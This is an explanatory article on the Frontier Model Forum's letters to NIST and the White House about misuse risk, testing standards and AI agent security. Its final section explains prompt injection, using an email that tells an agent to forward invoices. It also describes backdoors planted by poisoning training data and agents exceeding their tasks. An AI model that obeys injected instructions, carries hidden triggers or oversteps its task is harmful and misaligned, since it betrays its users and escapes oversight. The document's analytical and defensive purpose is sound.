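# The Frontier Model Forum's submissions to NIST and other US federal consultations

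## What is the Forum, and which federal consultations has it answered?

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is an American non-profit through which six large AI developers work together on severe risks from their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical papers on testing and securing such models, runs a private channel through which members warn one another of threats, and occasionally writes to the US government. As of 10 September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page listed five written responses to federal consultations. Four went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that writes technical guidance and standards, or to the AI institute inside it, and one went to the White House science office.

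### Members, money and the policy against lobbying

Member companies' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Our mission* page. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) puts operating revenue at $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, small sums for firms as large as its members. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme of grants for outside research, partly funded by philanthropic donors, including Schmidt Sciences and the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation.

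Under the criteria on the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page, a company can join only if it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and show that its internal safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also commit to at least three years of financial support. For membership purposes, the Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. The Forum deliberately made this definition looser than "the current state of the art" so that a developer some months behind the leader can still qualify.

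Chris Meserole, the executive director, runs the organisation under a board with one representative from each company. Four of the six board members in the annual report work in policy or public affairs: Anthropic's head of global affairs, Google DeepMind's head of frontier policy and public affairs, Meta's director of AI policy and governance, and OpenAI's head of national security policy. Microsoft's representative is its chief responsible AI officer, and Amazon's is a director in its cloud business. The board members therefore work close to the people who write their own companies' letters to Washington. A Forum position also has to be acceptable to all six competitors, and in its first letter to NIST the Forum described its comments as resting on "areas of consensus". When a Forum letter omits a point, disagreement among the members is as good an explanation as lack of interest.

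The Forum works mainly on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats and advanced cyber threats, where a model might help someone build a weapon or break into critical systems. Its four workstreams cover biology, cyber capabilities, the security of the models themselves, and frontier AI frameworks, which are developers' written policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what safeguards they apply if they find them. Many other organisations write to the same agencies about copyright, discrimination and jobs, which fall outside the Forum's focus.

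The Forum says it does not lobby. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the tax category that American trade associations and chambers of commerce use, and US law lets such bodies lobby, so the restriction is the Forum's own choice. In a written statement to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity on 4 June 2026, Meserole wrote that he would refrain from "advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures", and added in a footnote that the Forum has a policy against lobbying. The House published his statement in the same file as the *Testimony of Sandra Joyce* (2026), by the Google vice president who testified for the same hearing.

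How much this rules out is debatable. In the same statement, Meserole urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information about AI threats instead of creating new ones. He also called for clear guidance on what companies may tell each other under antitrust and export control law. Those are requests to government, even if they name no bill. The legal definition of lobbying is narrower than the everyday one. The Lobbying Disclosure Act does not count testimony to a congressional committee, or an answer to a Federal Register notice, as a lobbying contact. The Forum can therefore submit comment letters and stay within its policy in the legal sense, although the letters are still attempts to influence what the government does.

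### How a federal consultation works

An agency that wants outside views usually publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Sometimes the agency asks for comments on a draft. When it has only questions, it issues a request for information, normally before drafting anything. Anyone may respond at their own expense, as the Federal Register (2025) notice on the AI Action Plan stated.

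*FMF Comment on US AISI RFI* (2024), the Frontier Model Forum's submission on AI models for chemistry and biology, answers eight of the agency's questions and none from the second group. Respondents can choose which questions to answer.

Agencies commonly post the comments they receive. For the AI Action Plan, NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates research on networking and information technology, posted 10,068 responses with a disclaimer that they do not represent the government's views. An agency must respond to significant comments when it makes a binding regulation, but not after a request for information or a call for comments on voluntary guidance. In those cases, finding out whether a letter had an effect generally requires comparing the agency's text before and after.

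NIST's AI guidance is voluntary in the sense that NIST cannot fine a developer for ignoring it or hold back a model. The Forum called the guidelines at issue "voluntary" in its latest letter, *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). Companies still have reason to care about the wording, because NIST's texts can have influence outside the US. When NIST asked for views in 2025 on an outline for a standard on AI testing, it said the document should fit with the standards of ISO and IEC, two international bodies whose standards companies use around the world.

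### Executive Order 14110 and after

Much of NIST's early work on advanced AI came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023. Biden directed the agency to write, among other things, generative AI companions to its AI risk management framework and its guidance on secure software development, as well as guidelines for testing dual-use foundation models. These are broadly capable AI models that could also be used to seriously harm security or public safety. Much of this work was due within 270 days.

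NIST first issued a request for information about its assignments, which closed on 2 February 2024. On 29 April it posted four drafts for comment. One was AI 600-1, the generative AI profile, which applies the general risk framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The 270 days ended in late July, when the Commerce Department announced five products. They included the first draft of AI 800-1, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, from the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST that tests advanced AI and writes guidance on it. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) describes the draft as voluntary best practices for preventing deliberate misuse of models.

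President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan to secure American dominance in the field. The White House science office mentioned the revocation in its summary of the request for information on the plan. That summary is reproduced in *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*, by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an advocacy group. Later in 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Forum addressed its 2024 letters to the Institute's director and staff, and its 2026 letter to CAISI.

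### The five submissions

| Date of the Forum's letter | Agency | What the agency asked | Legal or political occasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 September 2024 | US AI Safety Institute, NIST | Comments on the first draft of AI 800-1, on preventing misuse of dual-use foundation models | Executive Order 14110; part of the 270-day release in July 2024 |
| 3 December 2024 | US AI Safety Institute, NIST | Information on the risks of AI models built for chemistry and biology, and on ways to assess and reduce them | The Institute's request for information of 4 October 2024, with Executive Order 14110 still in force |
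| 14 March 2025 | White House Office of Science and Technology Policy | Priority actions for the AI Action Plan | Executive Order 14179 of 23 January 2025 |
| 12 September 2025 | NIST | Comments on the outline of a standard for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) | NIST's Zero Drafts pilot, which prepares early texts for standards bodies |
| 9 March 2026 | CAISI, NIST | Information on the security of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision | CAISI's request for information of 8 January 2026, towards voluntary guidelines |

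Two of the letters respond to texts that NIST had already written. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comment on NIST Dual Use Report 800 1* (2024) responds to a full draft, so the Forum could refer to numbered practices in it. The Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) responds to only an outline, when the structure was still open. The Forum sent that letter on the last day for input to count towards NIST's first public draft.

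The other three letters answer open questions. NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) concerned specialised scientific tools such as protein design software, while the Forum's members mostly build general-purpose models. The Forum acknowledged this mismatch and wrote mainly about what happens when the two kinds of model work together. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) was much closer to the members' products. The Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) to the Action Plan request is the only one of the five letters that went to the White House, and it concerns what the government as a whole should fund and coordinate.

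### The consultations it is wrongly thought to have answered

NIST's lists of commenters on the first consultations under Executive Order 14110 do not include the Frontier Model Forum, even though the Forum exists to deal with the kind of risk that the order addressed.

The Forum is not named in any of the roughly 240 entries NIST published for the request that closed on 2 February 2024. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each responded under their own names, though Amazon and Meta had not yet joined the Forum. Thirteen entries are anonymous, but the Forum posts its public comments on its own website, so it would have had little reason to submit one anonymously.

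The Forum is also absent from NIST's list of commenters on AI 600-1, the generative AI profile. The only entries under F are FAR AI and the Future of Life Institute. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are among the commenters, most of whom wrote in by early June 2024. The Forum isn't listed for two of the other drafts from April 2024 either. NIST (2024) names Google and OpenAI among those who commented on the secure software guidance, and NIST names Microsoft and OpenAI for the plan on international AI standards. Anyone who cites "the Forum's comments" on the generative AI profile is probably thinking of a letter that a member company sent on its own behalf.

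The Forum's own list agrees with NIST's, since its earliest entry is the letter of September 2024. The Forum files only what its members have agreed, so it may have had little to submit earlier. When the February request closed, it had published one issue brief, an explainer on red teaming (attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses). A second, on measuring the computing power used in training, followed in May. The briefs on safety evaluations and security practices that it relied on in the AI 800-1 letter came out on 31 July 2024, after both consultations had ended. This explanation is an inference from the publication dates, and the Forum may have had other reasons.

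The Forum's list of its submissions does not include responses to three later or related consultations. The US AI Safety Institute released a second draft of AI 800-1 on 15 January 2025 and again took comments, as the Center for AI Policy's *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025) records. In 2024, the Commerce Department proposed making developers of the most powerful models report to the government, and it also consulted on models whose weights (the trained parameters) anyone can download. Because the Forum compiles the list itself, a missing entry is weaker evidence that it did not respond than absence from an agency's own record of comments would be.

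The Forum also reaches NIST and Congress by means other than letters. On 8 February 2024, six days after the first consultation closed, it announced that it had joined the US AI Safety Institute's consortium of outside organisations as a founding member, which may be one source of the confusion. On 14 May 2026 it gave a talk at a NIST workshop. In its slides, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the Forum distinguishes the voluntary exchange of warnings among developers from formal incident reports to an authority, and advises against rules under which sharing a warning would accidentally trigger a formal report. Three weeks later, Meserole argued in his House testimony that the cyber abilities of the newest models followed a long-running trend and should not have surprised policymakers.

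## What did the Forum ask NIST to change in 2024, and did NIST do it?

In its letter of 9 September 2024, the Frontier Model Forum (2024) asked NIST for four clarifications to AI 800-1, the draft guidance on preventing misuse of powerful AI models. NIST's second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), came out four months later. It made the clarification the Forum wanted on marginal risk and partly made the other three. It is hard to tell whether the letter caused these changes, because many others commented on the first draft and some wanted similar things.

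### The first draft

The July 2024 draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), covers only deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help build weapons, break into computer systems or make sexual images of children. NIST left out bias, hallucination and accidents. It wrote mainly for the companies that first develop a model, and gave them seven objectives:

1. Anticipate misuse before building the model, by listing who might misuse it, for what task and with what result.
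2. Decide how much misuse risk is unacceptable, and plan how to stay below that level.
3. Protect the model from theft, and pause development if the risk of theft is too high.
4. Measure the risk, by testing what the model can do and by having red teams try to get past its safeguards.
5. Release the model only once the risk is under control.
6. Watch for misuse after release, and protect outside researchers who report problems in good faith.
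7. Tell the public and other relevant bodies how the company manages these risks.

Under each objective NIST suggested practices, and for each practice it listed records that a developer could share as evidence of having followed it.

The Forum welcomed most of NIST's draft. It praised NIST for paying attention to model security and for admitting that misuse is hard to measure when threats keep changing and good data are scarce. None of the Forum's four requests would have removed a practice from the draft.

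### The four requests

NIST had told developers to estimate how much a model would help an attacker compared with the resources the attacker already has. This describes marginal risk, but NIST did not use the term, and the Frontier Model Forum asked whether NIST meant to adopt the approach explicitly. The Forum asked because a search engine can also turn up dangerous information. Finding such information in a model's answer is therefore weak evidence of how much danger the model adds.

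The Forum wrote in a footnote that absolute risk can instead be the better measure for societal harms such as bias, where it matters more whether a system is biased at all than whether it is more biased than competing systems. The Forum's issue brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, which this part of the letter draws on, advises evaluators to choose between the two measures according to context. NIST had already excluded bias from AI 800-1, so the footnote called for no change to the draft.

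Second, the Frontier Model Forum asked NIST to clarify its suggestion to consult outside people with "relevant expertise" on how attackers might misuse a model, and whether that meant scientific expertise in particular. For biology, the Forum recommended microbiologists, virologists and others with laboratory experience, because they can judge whether a plan that looks alarming would work in practice.

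The Forum agreed that outsiders can only check a company's test results if they can see how it tests its models, but it gave three reasons for withholding some details. Published tests can contain dangerous information, and they can show attackers how to get around a model's protections. Public test questions can also end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well through memorization. The Forum suggested publishing some of the prompts and data and withholding the rest.

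Finally, the Forum wanted NIST to distinguish models from systems. A company usually sells a model inside a product that adds safeguards, for example by inserting protective instructions into a user's prompt. The bare model and the product can therefore behave differently, and the Forum recommended testing both. Testing only the product would also reveal little about what a thief could do with the model alone.

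### How marginal risk works, and the problem of the moving baseline

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people attempt a harmful task, and 2% would succeed with existing tools but 3% succeed with a new model. The absolute risk is 30 successes, but the marginal risk is 10, because 20 people would have succeeded without the model. In general, if *N* people try, and their chance of success is *p₀* without the model and *p₁* with it, the model adds *N* × (*p₁* − *p₀*) successes.

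A model can also add risk by leading more people to attempt the task. If it now looks easy enough that 1,500 people try and 3% succeed, there are 45 successes, and the marginal risk rises from 10 to 25. In its second draft, NIST counted both effects and any increase in the harm each attack does.

The main objection to marginal risk is that the baseline moves. Suppose company A releases its model first and raises attackers' success rate from 2% to 3%. Company B then finishes a model that would also give attackers a 3% chance. If A's model now counts as an existing tool, B's baseline is 3% and its model adds nothing. B, and companies C and D after it, can all truthfully report zero marginal risk, although the success rate is 50% higher than before A's release. Similarly, ten successive models that each add 0.2 percentage points would double the original 2%, and every developer could call its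 own contribution negligible.

NIST's wording allows this, since in both drafts it told developers to include existing models among an attacker's alternatives. The Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) uses a similar test, describing frontier AI frameworks as especially valuable where a model is more than "a similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

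The best reply is that developers can track both marginal risk and total risk. Marginal risk is useful for a single decision, because if A's model stays on the market, B prevents no attacks by withholding an equivalent one. To track total risk, someone also has to keep measuring the baseline. In its second draft, NIST listed baseline risk and marginal risk separately in its guidance on assessing chemical and biological misuse, and told developers to update their estimates when the wider environment changes. A developer could also keep the baseline constant, for instance by comparing people who use the model with people who have only the internet and ordinary software. Measured that way, B's model adds one percentage point, just as A's did.

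The baseline also depends on what attackers can actually get from A. If A's product reliably refuses to help with the task, the baseline is still 2%, and B can't excuse its own model by pointing to what A's could do without safeguards. If A has published its model's weights, it can hardly take them back, so the higher baseline is probably permanent.

This reply deals with the measurement problem better than with the incentives. NIST's objectives apply to one developer's model at a time, so no developer has to act when the total becomes too high.

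### What changed in the second draft

| The Forum's request | NIST, first draft (July 2024) | NIST, second draft (January 2025) | Did NIST do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether the approach is one of marginal risk | Compares the model with "alternative resources that are available to that actor"; does not use the term | Covers the "additional or novel misuse risk that a model introduces (i.e., the marginal risk)" | Yes |
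| Say what counts as relevant expertise | "external experts with relevant expertise and responsibilities" | No general definition; the appendix on chemical and biological misuse names fields such as virology, synthetic biology and biosecurity | Partly |
| Balance openness about evaluations against the harm of disclosure | Share as much detail as possible "without introducing risks to public safety" | Keeps that limit; developers may need to "calibrate the amount and type of information shared externally" | Mostly |
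| Distinguish models from systems | Refers to "model and system safeguards"; does not define a system | Test the model without safeguards, with them, and "integrated into a downstream system or interface"; still no definition | Partly |

The NIST appendix lists a broader range of expertise than the Forum did. NIST advised combining scientists with security experts, and in a note it added law enforcement and biodefence. But the main text became weaker on independence. In the first draft, NIST told developers to rely on red teams of outside experts who were "meaningfully independent" of the company. In the second, independence is one of several factors to consider when choosing a team. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a civil liberties non-profit, argued in its comment on the second draft that developers should not rely only on their own experts, who have a stake in the result.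 It also asked for social scientists, who know more than laboratory scientists about how criminals behave.

The change on disclosure was partly one of emphasis, because the first draft already had a safety limit and asked for only a representative subset of the test data. NIST added detail, suggesting that for chemical and biological risks, companies could publish their general method, broad categories of attacker and how they chose their experts. Detailed attack scenarios, risk estimates for particular scenarios and newly discovered routes to harm might go only to a limited group. NIST still wanted developers to describe each evaluation in enough detail for someone to reproduce it, so it did not fully accept the case for secrecy. It also dropped a recommendation that recipients of information about a company's risk management be independent and able to hold the company to account, though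 the Forum's letter had not asked for this change.

NIST moved towards the Frontier Model Forum's position on marginal risk, and the match is close enough to suggest influence, but the comparison can't show why NIST made the change. The Forum had quoted a definition of the term from a report on open models by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), and NIST cites the same report beside its new sentence. But the NTIA is also part of the Commerce Department, so NIST hardly needed the Forum to point the report out. NIST announced the second draft in *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, where it lists the emphasis on marginal risk among the main changes and thanks more than 70 experts for their feedback, but doesn't link any change to a particular comment. Among other groups, CDT was pleased that NIST had taken up several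 of its themes, and the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, announced that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

AI 800-1 seems to have remained a draft. Five days after the second draft appeared, President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, one of the legal bases that NIST cited for the guidance. NIST nevertheless kept the comment period open until 15 March 2025. In March 2026, Werner (2024) added a note to the news article *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* that the guidance was still an active initiative as of August 2025. It could have been finalized or replaced since then, but there is no evidence of either.

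### What others wanted from the same draft

The Forum's letter was milder than some of the other comments. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a comment by Schuett, Williams and colleagues with the same title as the draft, questioned how NIST wanted companies to decide whether to release a model. The researchers work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in Oxford, but wrote in their own names. NIST had proposed that a developer estimate the risk of harm and compare it with a risk threshold, a limit on the probability and severity of harm. The GovAI researchers considered such estimates too unreliable to settle the decision. They preferred capability thresholds, under which a company tests for specific dangerous abilities and releases a model only if it lacks them or has adequate safeguards. They would use risk thresholds mainly to help set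 the capability thresholds.

The GovAI researchers also wanted developers of the most capable models to adopt a safety framework and to prepare a safety case before release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries already use them. In the second draft, NIST replaced its advice on setting a risk threshold with advice to choose safeguards suited to a model's expected capabilities. This is closer to what the researchers had proposed, although NIST did not add safety cases to its objectives.

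The Forum did not ask NIST to change anything on thresholds or frameworks, even though frontier AI frameworks are one of its main subjects. Schuett and colleagues named three of its members, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as having published such frameworks by then. The other members had not yet published theirs, so the Forum may not have had a common position to offer.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of highly capable AI, wanted stronger thresholds. MIRI (2024) proposed numerical limits, such as not releasing a model if there is more than a 1 in 1,000 chance that doing so leads to over 1,000 deaths. It wanted outsiders to review any limits that developers set. MIRI admitted that nobody yet has a good way to tell whether a model exceeds such a limit, so for the most severe risks it wanted an independently assessed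 safety case.

The Frontier Model Forum and MIRI agreed that the science of testing is immature. The Forum therefore wanted NIST to update its guidance as methods improve, while MIRI argued that if a company can't tell what a powerful model can do, it may be wrong to release it widely. MIRI also asked for later guidance on accidents and on misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend. NIST kept accidents outside the scope of the second draft.

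There was more agreement on disclosure. MIRI accepted that some test results are too dangerous to publish, but it wanted companies to publish by default, after checking for risks, and to share anything sensitive with a restricted audience. Schuett and colleagues suggested reporting certain sensitive findings directly to the government. Both proposals address a weakness in the Forum's proposal. If a company alone decides which of its tests to hide, outsiders can't tell whether it is hiding dangerous details or embarrassing results.

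NetChoice, a trade association of internet businesses, opposed the guidance altogether. It argued that NIST has no authority to write guidance this extensive, because "voluntary" guidance becomes compulsory in practice when federal agencies put NIST standards into their contracts, states write them into law, courts use them to judge whether a company was careless, and investors and insurers demand compliance. NetChoice concluded that only Congress should make such rules.

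The argument about contracts and courts is serious and would apply to much of what NIST publishes. Other bodies can make NIST's advice binding, but that doesn't mean NIST has exceeded its own powers. Parts of the comment are also irrelevant, including a long passage on labelling AI content in political advertising, which AI 800-1 does not cover. In the second draft, NIST added "voluntary" to the opening sentence and stressed that companies could meet the objectives in ways they "deem appropriate". The Forum did not question NIST's authority, and offered to help the US AI Safety Institute develop better tests.

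### The December letter on chemical and biological models

In its letter of 3 December 2024, the Frontier Model Forum was mainly concerned with general-purpose models working with specialised chemistry and biology tools. These tools may be hard to use without scientific training, but a general-purpose model could help an untrained person use them or could operate them on its own.

Combining models complicates the idea of marginal risk, because two models might each add little risk when tested alone but a good deal together. The Forum asked NIST to treat the risks of combined systems as a separate research area, noting that very little threat modelling had yet dealt with them. In threat modelling, experts help work out who might try to cause harm, what they would have to do, and which steps most of them could not get past. Evaluators can then test whether AI makes those steps easier. The Forum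 wanted people with laboratory experience to take part, and wanted to know how far the experts agree on the likelihood and severity of each threat.

It also asked for controlled studies, often called uplift studies, which compare how well people do a task with and without AI. These come closer to measuring marginal risk than a written test of the model, because they show what a person gains from using it. In the second draft of AI 800-1, NIST said uplift studies are generally more reliable evidence than experts' opinions of a model's answers, but warned that the laboratory versions need a lot of resources. It added that researchers should look closely at the best performers, since a few very successful participants could matter even if the average hardly changes.

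NIST published that draft only six weeks after the Forum's letter, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence. The draft left the assessment of specialised chemical and biological models out of scope, although it suggested testing general-purpose models with specialised tools on safe substitute tasks. The Forum mostly requested research, including possible cooperation between NIST and the Department of Energy on testing scientific models, and it is difficult to tell from a guidance document whether NIST met such requests.

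On reporting, the Frontier Model Forum repeated its September argument that openness has drawbacks. Besides dangerous information, it mentioned "attention hazards", meaning that publicity about a threat can itself lead people to consider carrying it out. This time it added that governments' national AI safety institutes could use their technical knowledge and wide contacts to help set norms for what developers report and to whom. It did not propose any particular norms, or explain who should decide if a developer and an institute disagreed about publishing a result.

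## What has the Forum asked for since 2025?

In its letters since 2025, the Forum has mainly asked the US government to test advanced AI and to write better guidance on how to test it. The White House included much of this in its AI Action Plan. NIST has since published guidance on AI agents that covers part of what the Forum wanted. However, the testing standard on which the Forum gave its most detailed advice was still an outline in July 2026.

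### The AI Action Plan

The Frontier Model Forum (2025) wrote to the White House science office less than two months after President Trump took office. It made three requests, mostly for the government to continue or expand existing work.

The Forum's first request was to fund the science of measuring AI. It argued that this science is young and that many questions remain about how to test the most capable models and reduce their risks. It wanted research designs that others could replicate, better methods of managing risk, and more involvement of scientists who know the dangerous fields. It suggested that NIST and the Department of Energy's national laboratories do the work.

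The White House largely agreed in *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, which has a section on building an "evaluations ecosystem". The law firm McDermott, in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, describes a proposed consortium, led by NIST, to develop new measurement science and common metrics. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, adds that NIST would publish guidelines to help federal agencies run their own evaluations, and that the Pentagon's research agency would fund work on making AI easier to understand and control. Agencies would use the guidelines for a somewhat different purpose, to check whether an AI product suits their work and complies with the law, whereas the Forum was concerned with national security and public safety.

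Second, the Forum asked the United States to lead on international standards, which it said would reduce fragmentation and spread practices that reflect democratic values. It also wanted the United States to work more closely with foreign government bodies that test AI, such as the UK AI Security Institute. It argued that this cooperation would help American models gain trust abroad and let the institutes pool their findings.

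The match is weaker on cooperation with foreign testing institutes, which none of the plan's section headings mentions. The plan's section on international governance bodies is about countering Chinese influence in them. ANSI (2025), the organisation that coordinates American standards work, lists recommendations for NIST-led efforts in fields such as health care, energy and agriculture, where the White House thought a lack of standards was slowing AI adoption.

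Third, the Forum wanted the government to keep testing models for national security risks, before and after release, with companies taking part voluntarily. Governments hold intelligence about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that no company has, so a company testing alone may not know which of a model's answers would help a weapons programme. Anthropic and OpenAI had already agreed to such testing with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024.

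This request fared best. The White House's AI Action Plan told CAISI to work with frontier developers on evaluating the national security risks of their models, Cybersecurity Dive reported. *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) put the section with this instruction first among the plan's promising parts.

The Forum also asked for testbeds at places such as Sandia National Laboratories, which does much of the engineering for American nuclear weapons. The White House proposed testbeds too, but McDermott describes them as places to pilot AI in sectors such as agriculture, transport and health care. Those pilots would not test whether a model can help build a weapon, so this part of the request went mostly unmet.

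The Forum should not get credit for the parts that do match. The White House had more than 10,000 responses to choose from, and it did not need an outside suggestion to continue an existing testing programme.

Progress on the plan has been uneven. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) found that more than half of the plan's 103 recommendations had made publicly verifiable progress by 27 August 2026. On measurement, NIST announced a platform called the AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026. It will provide exclusive data for grading models in selected areas, according to *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026). If NIST can keep those data private, developers can't accidentally train on them, which was one of the Forum's worries about published tests in 2024.

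In November NIST also released a first draft on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), with comments open until 22 February 2027. ("SI" is short for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.) The Forum had asked for studies of this kind in December 2024 and for rigorous research designs in March 2025, so the draft's subject is close to what the Forum wanted.

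The body that does the testing is in worse shape. By October 2026 CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget and less than the Forum's own grant fund. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre had also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and Congress began asking why in August. It still issues guidance, such as the November draft. But the Forum had asked for government testing partly to help a young science mature, and outside researchers can learn little from unpublished results.

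### The testing standard

In July 2025, NIST released its TEVV outline for a standard on testing all kinds of AI. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) argued in its September reply that one set of instructions would not suit both narrow and general-purpose systems, using a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays as an example.

Such a program always receives the same kind of input and gives one of a few possible answers. It makes mistakes, and no one can prove mathematically that it will be right, but testers know what a mistake looks like. They can run the program on X-rays from patients whose condition is already known and count the missed cases and false alarms. A standard could specify how many X-rays they need and which error rates to report.

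The Forum wanted NIST to state more clearly how hard it is to specify the capabilities and risks of general-purpose models in advance. The same model might edit a contract, find a flaw in a piece of software or explain a laboratory technique, and developers don't always know beforehand what a new model will be able to do. Testers can measure a dangerous ability only if someone thinks to look for it. NIST had already acknowledged related problems in the outline, including that formal verification is often impossible for large models and that tests of them usually yield probabilities.

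In their frontier AI frameworks, companies deal with the problem by starting from a few severe outcomes, such as a biological attack, and using threat modelling to decide what to test. This makes the task manageable, but a developer can still miss a danger that none of its experts imagined.

The Forum asked NIST to put guidance based on these practices in a separate appendix. It recommended its own technical reports as a source, especially two. One covers ways to assess capabilities, including comparisons between models, tests of the bottlenecks that hold attackers back, and threat simulations. The other covers outside assessors, who can confirm a company's results, apply their own methods, or add skills the company lacks.

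An appendix makes sense because, without one, NIST would have to either require threat modelling from the maker of an X-ray program or leave it out for everybody. But on its project page, NIST describes the future standard as a general framework that will not focus on specific testing methods, which are what the Forum wanted to add. NIST also looks for topics "mature enough for standardization", while the Forum had told the White House only six months earlier that the science was nascent. Limiting the appendix to well-tried practices could reconcile these two positions, but it would then be shorter than the Forum's reports.

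The Forum's reports draw on the expertise of its member firms, and a standard modelled on what those firms already do would be easy for them to meet. The Forum did tell NIST to use "similar emerging practices" as well, and its support for outside assessors partly answers the objection. NIST would still have good reason to compare the reports with work by people who don't depend on the companies.

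NIST plans to submit its text to an international standards organisation as a proposal, which the organisation's own experts can change. The Forum wanted the text to go to SC 42, the joint ISO and IEC subcommittee on AI, and to extend existing standards without displacing them. It argued that developers distribute the same models worldwide, so countries should test them in compatible ways. Compatible tests would suit the Forum's members, who would otherwise face different tests in different markets, but they would also make results easier for governments to compare.

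Three requests from 2024 returned at the end of the letter:

- **Marginal risk.** NIST had already adopted the term in its second draft on misuse. The Forum now wanted it in the testing standard too, particularly for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.
- **Domain experts.** For biology, the Forum again named microbiologists and virologists, and this time added biochemists and specified advanced degrees as well as laboratory experience.
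- **Models and systems.** NIST had again used both words without defining them. The Forum noted that some risks depend on how people use a product, so testers can assess them only in the finished application.

The Forum did not repeat its fourth request of 2024, for room to withhold details of sensitive tests. Instead it raised a new point, asking NIST to say whether the standard would cover conformity assessment, the formal process of checking that a product meets a standard, as well as the tests developers run to find and fix problems. Both may use the same methods, but an assessor has to decide whether a model passes and so needs a clear criterion.

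It is too early to tell what NIST thinks of the Forum's requests. As of 30 July 2026, NIST listed only an outline for the testing standard. The pilot's other document, on how companies should describe their models and datasets to the public, had reached a full draft that month. Jesse Dunietz, who leads NIST's group on AI standards and guidelines, wrote in slides titled *AI Standards Zero Drafts* that staff were drafting text from the outlines and the feedback they had received.

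### The security of AI agents

In its answer to CAISI's request of January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) wrote that ordinary computer security can control an agent's surroundings and tools, but was not designed for the risks that come from the model itself. It named four main concerns:

1. Rogue action, in which an agent does something harmful, unintended or against policy.
2. Disclosure of sensitive data, which is harder to contain when one agent can reach many tools and files.
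3. Integrity attacks, in which someone tampers with a model, for example by poisoning its training data, so that it behaves normally until a trigger sets off a hidden behaviour.
4. Unsafe configuration, such as weak authentication or use of an agent for purposes it was not built for.

Much of the letter is about prompt injection, an attack in which someone places instructions in material that an agent will read. If a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails, and one email contains the sentence "forward all invoices to this address", the agent may obey. A language model receives the request and the email as one run of text and has no fully reliable way to tell commands from information. Developers can train models to resist these attacks and add filters, but the Forum called the weakness "currently unsolved".

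The Forum said prompt injection is a core cause of rogue action and makes data leaks more likely. It also warned that a badly configured agent can turn a small manipulation into a wide breach. It proposed defending against this by combining fixed rules with more flexible ones applied by reasoning about the situation. In the email example, a fixed rule might stop the agent from sending anything to a new address without the user's approval, regardless of what the model had concluded from what it read.

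NIST listed three sources of risk in its request: attacks through the data a model reads or learns from, deliberately planted backdoors, and uncompromised models that cause harm because they pursue the wrong objective or satisfy a task's wording in a way nobody wanted. The Forum had much to say about the first two. On the third, it noted that agents can be unpredictable and develop behaviour nobody programmed, but it did not discuss misaligned objectives.

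By autumn 2026, developers had disclosed incidents in which agents went beyond what they had been asked to do, and ABC News had reported growing public anxiety about out-of-control agents. Even perfect resistance to prompt injection would not have prevented some of these incidents, because they involved no attacker. The Forum could not have foreseen them in March, but CAISI had invited comment on this kind of failure.

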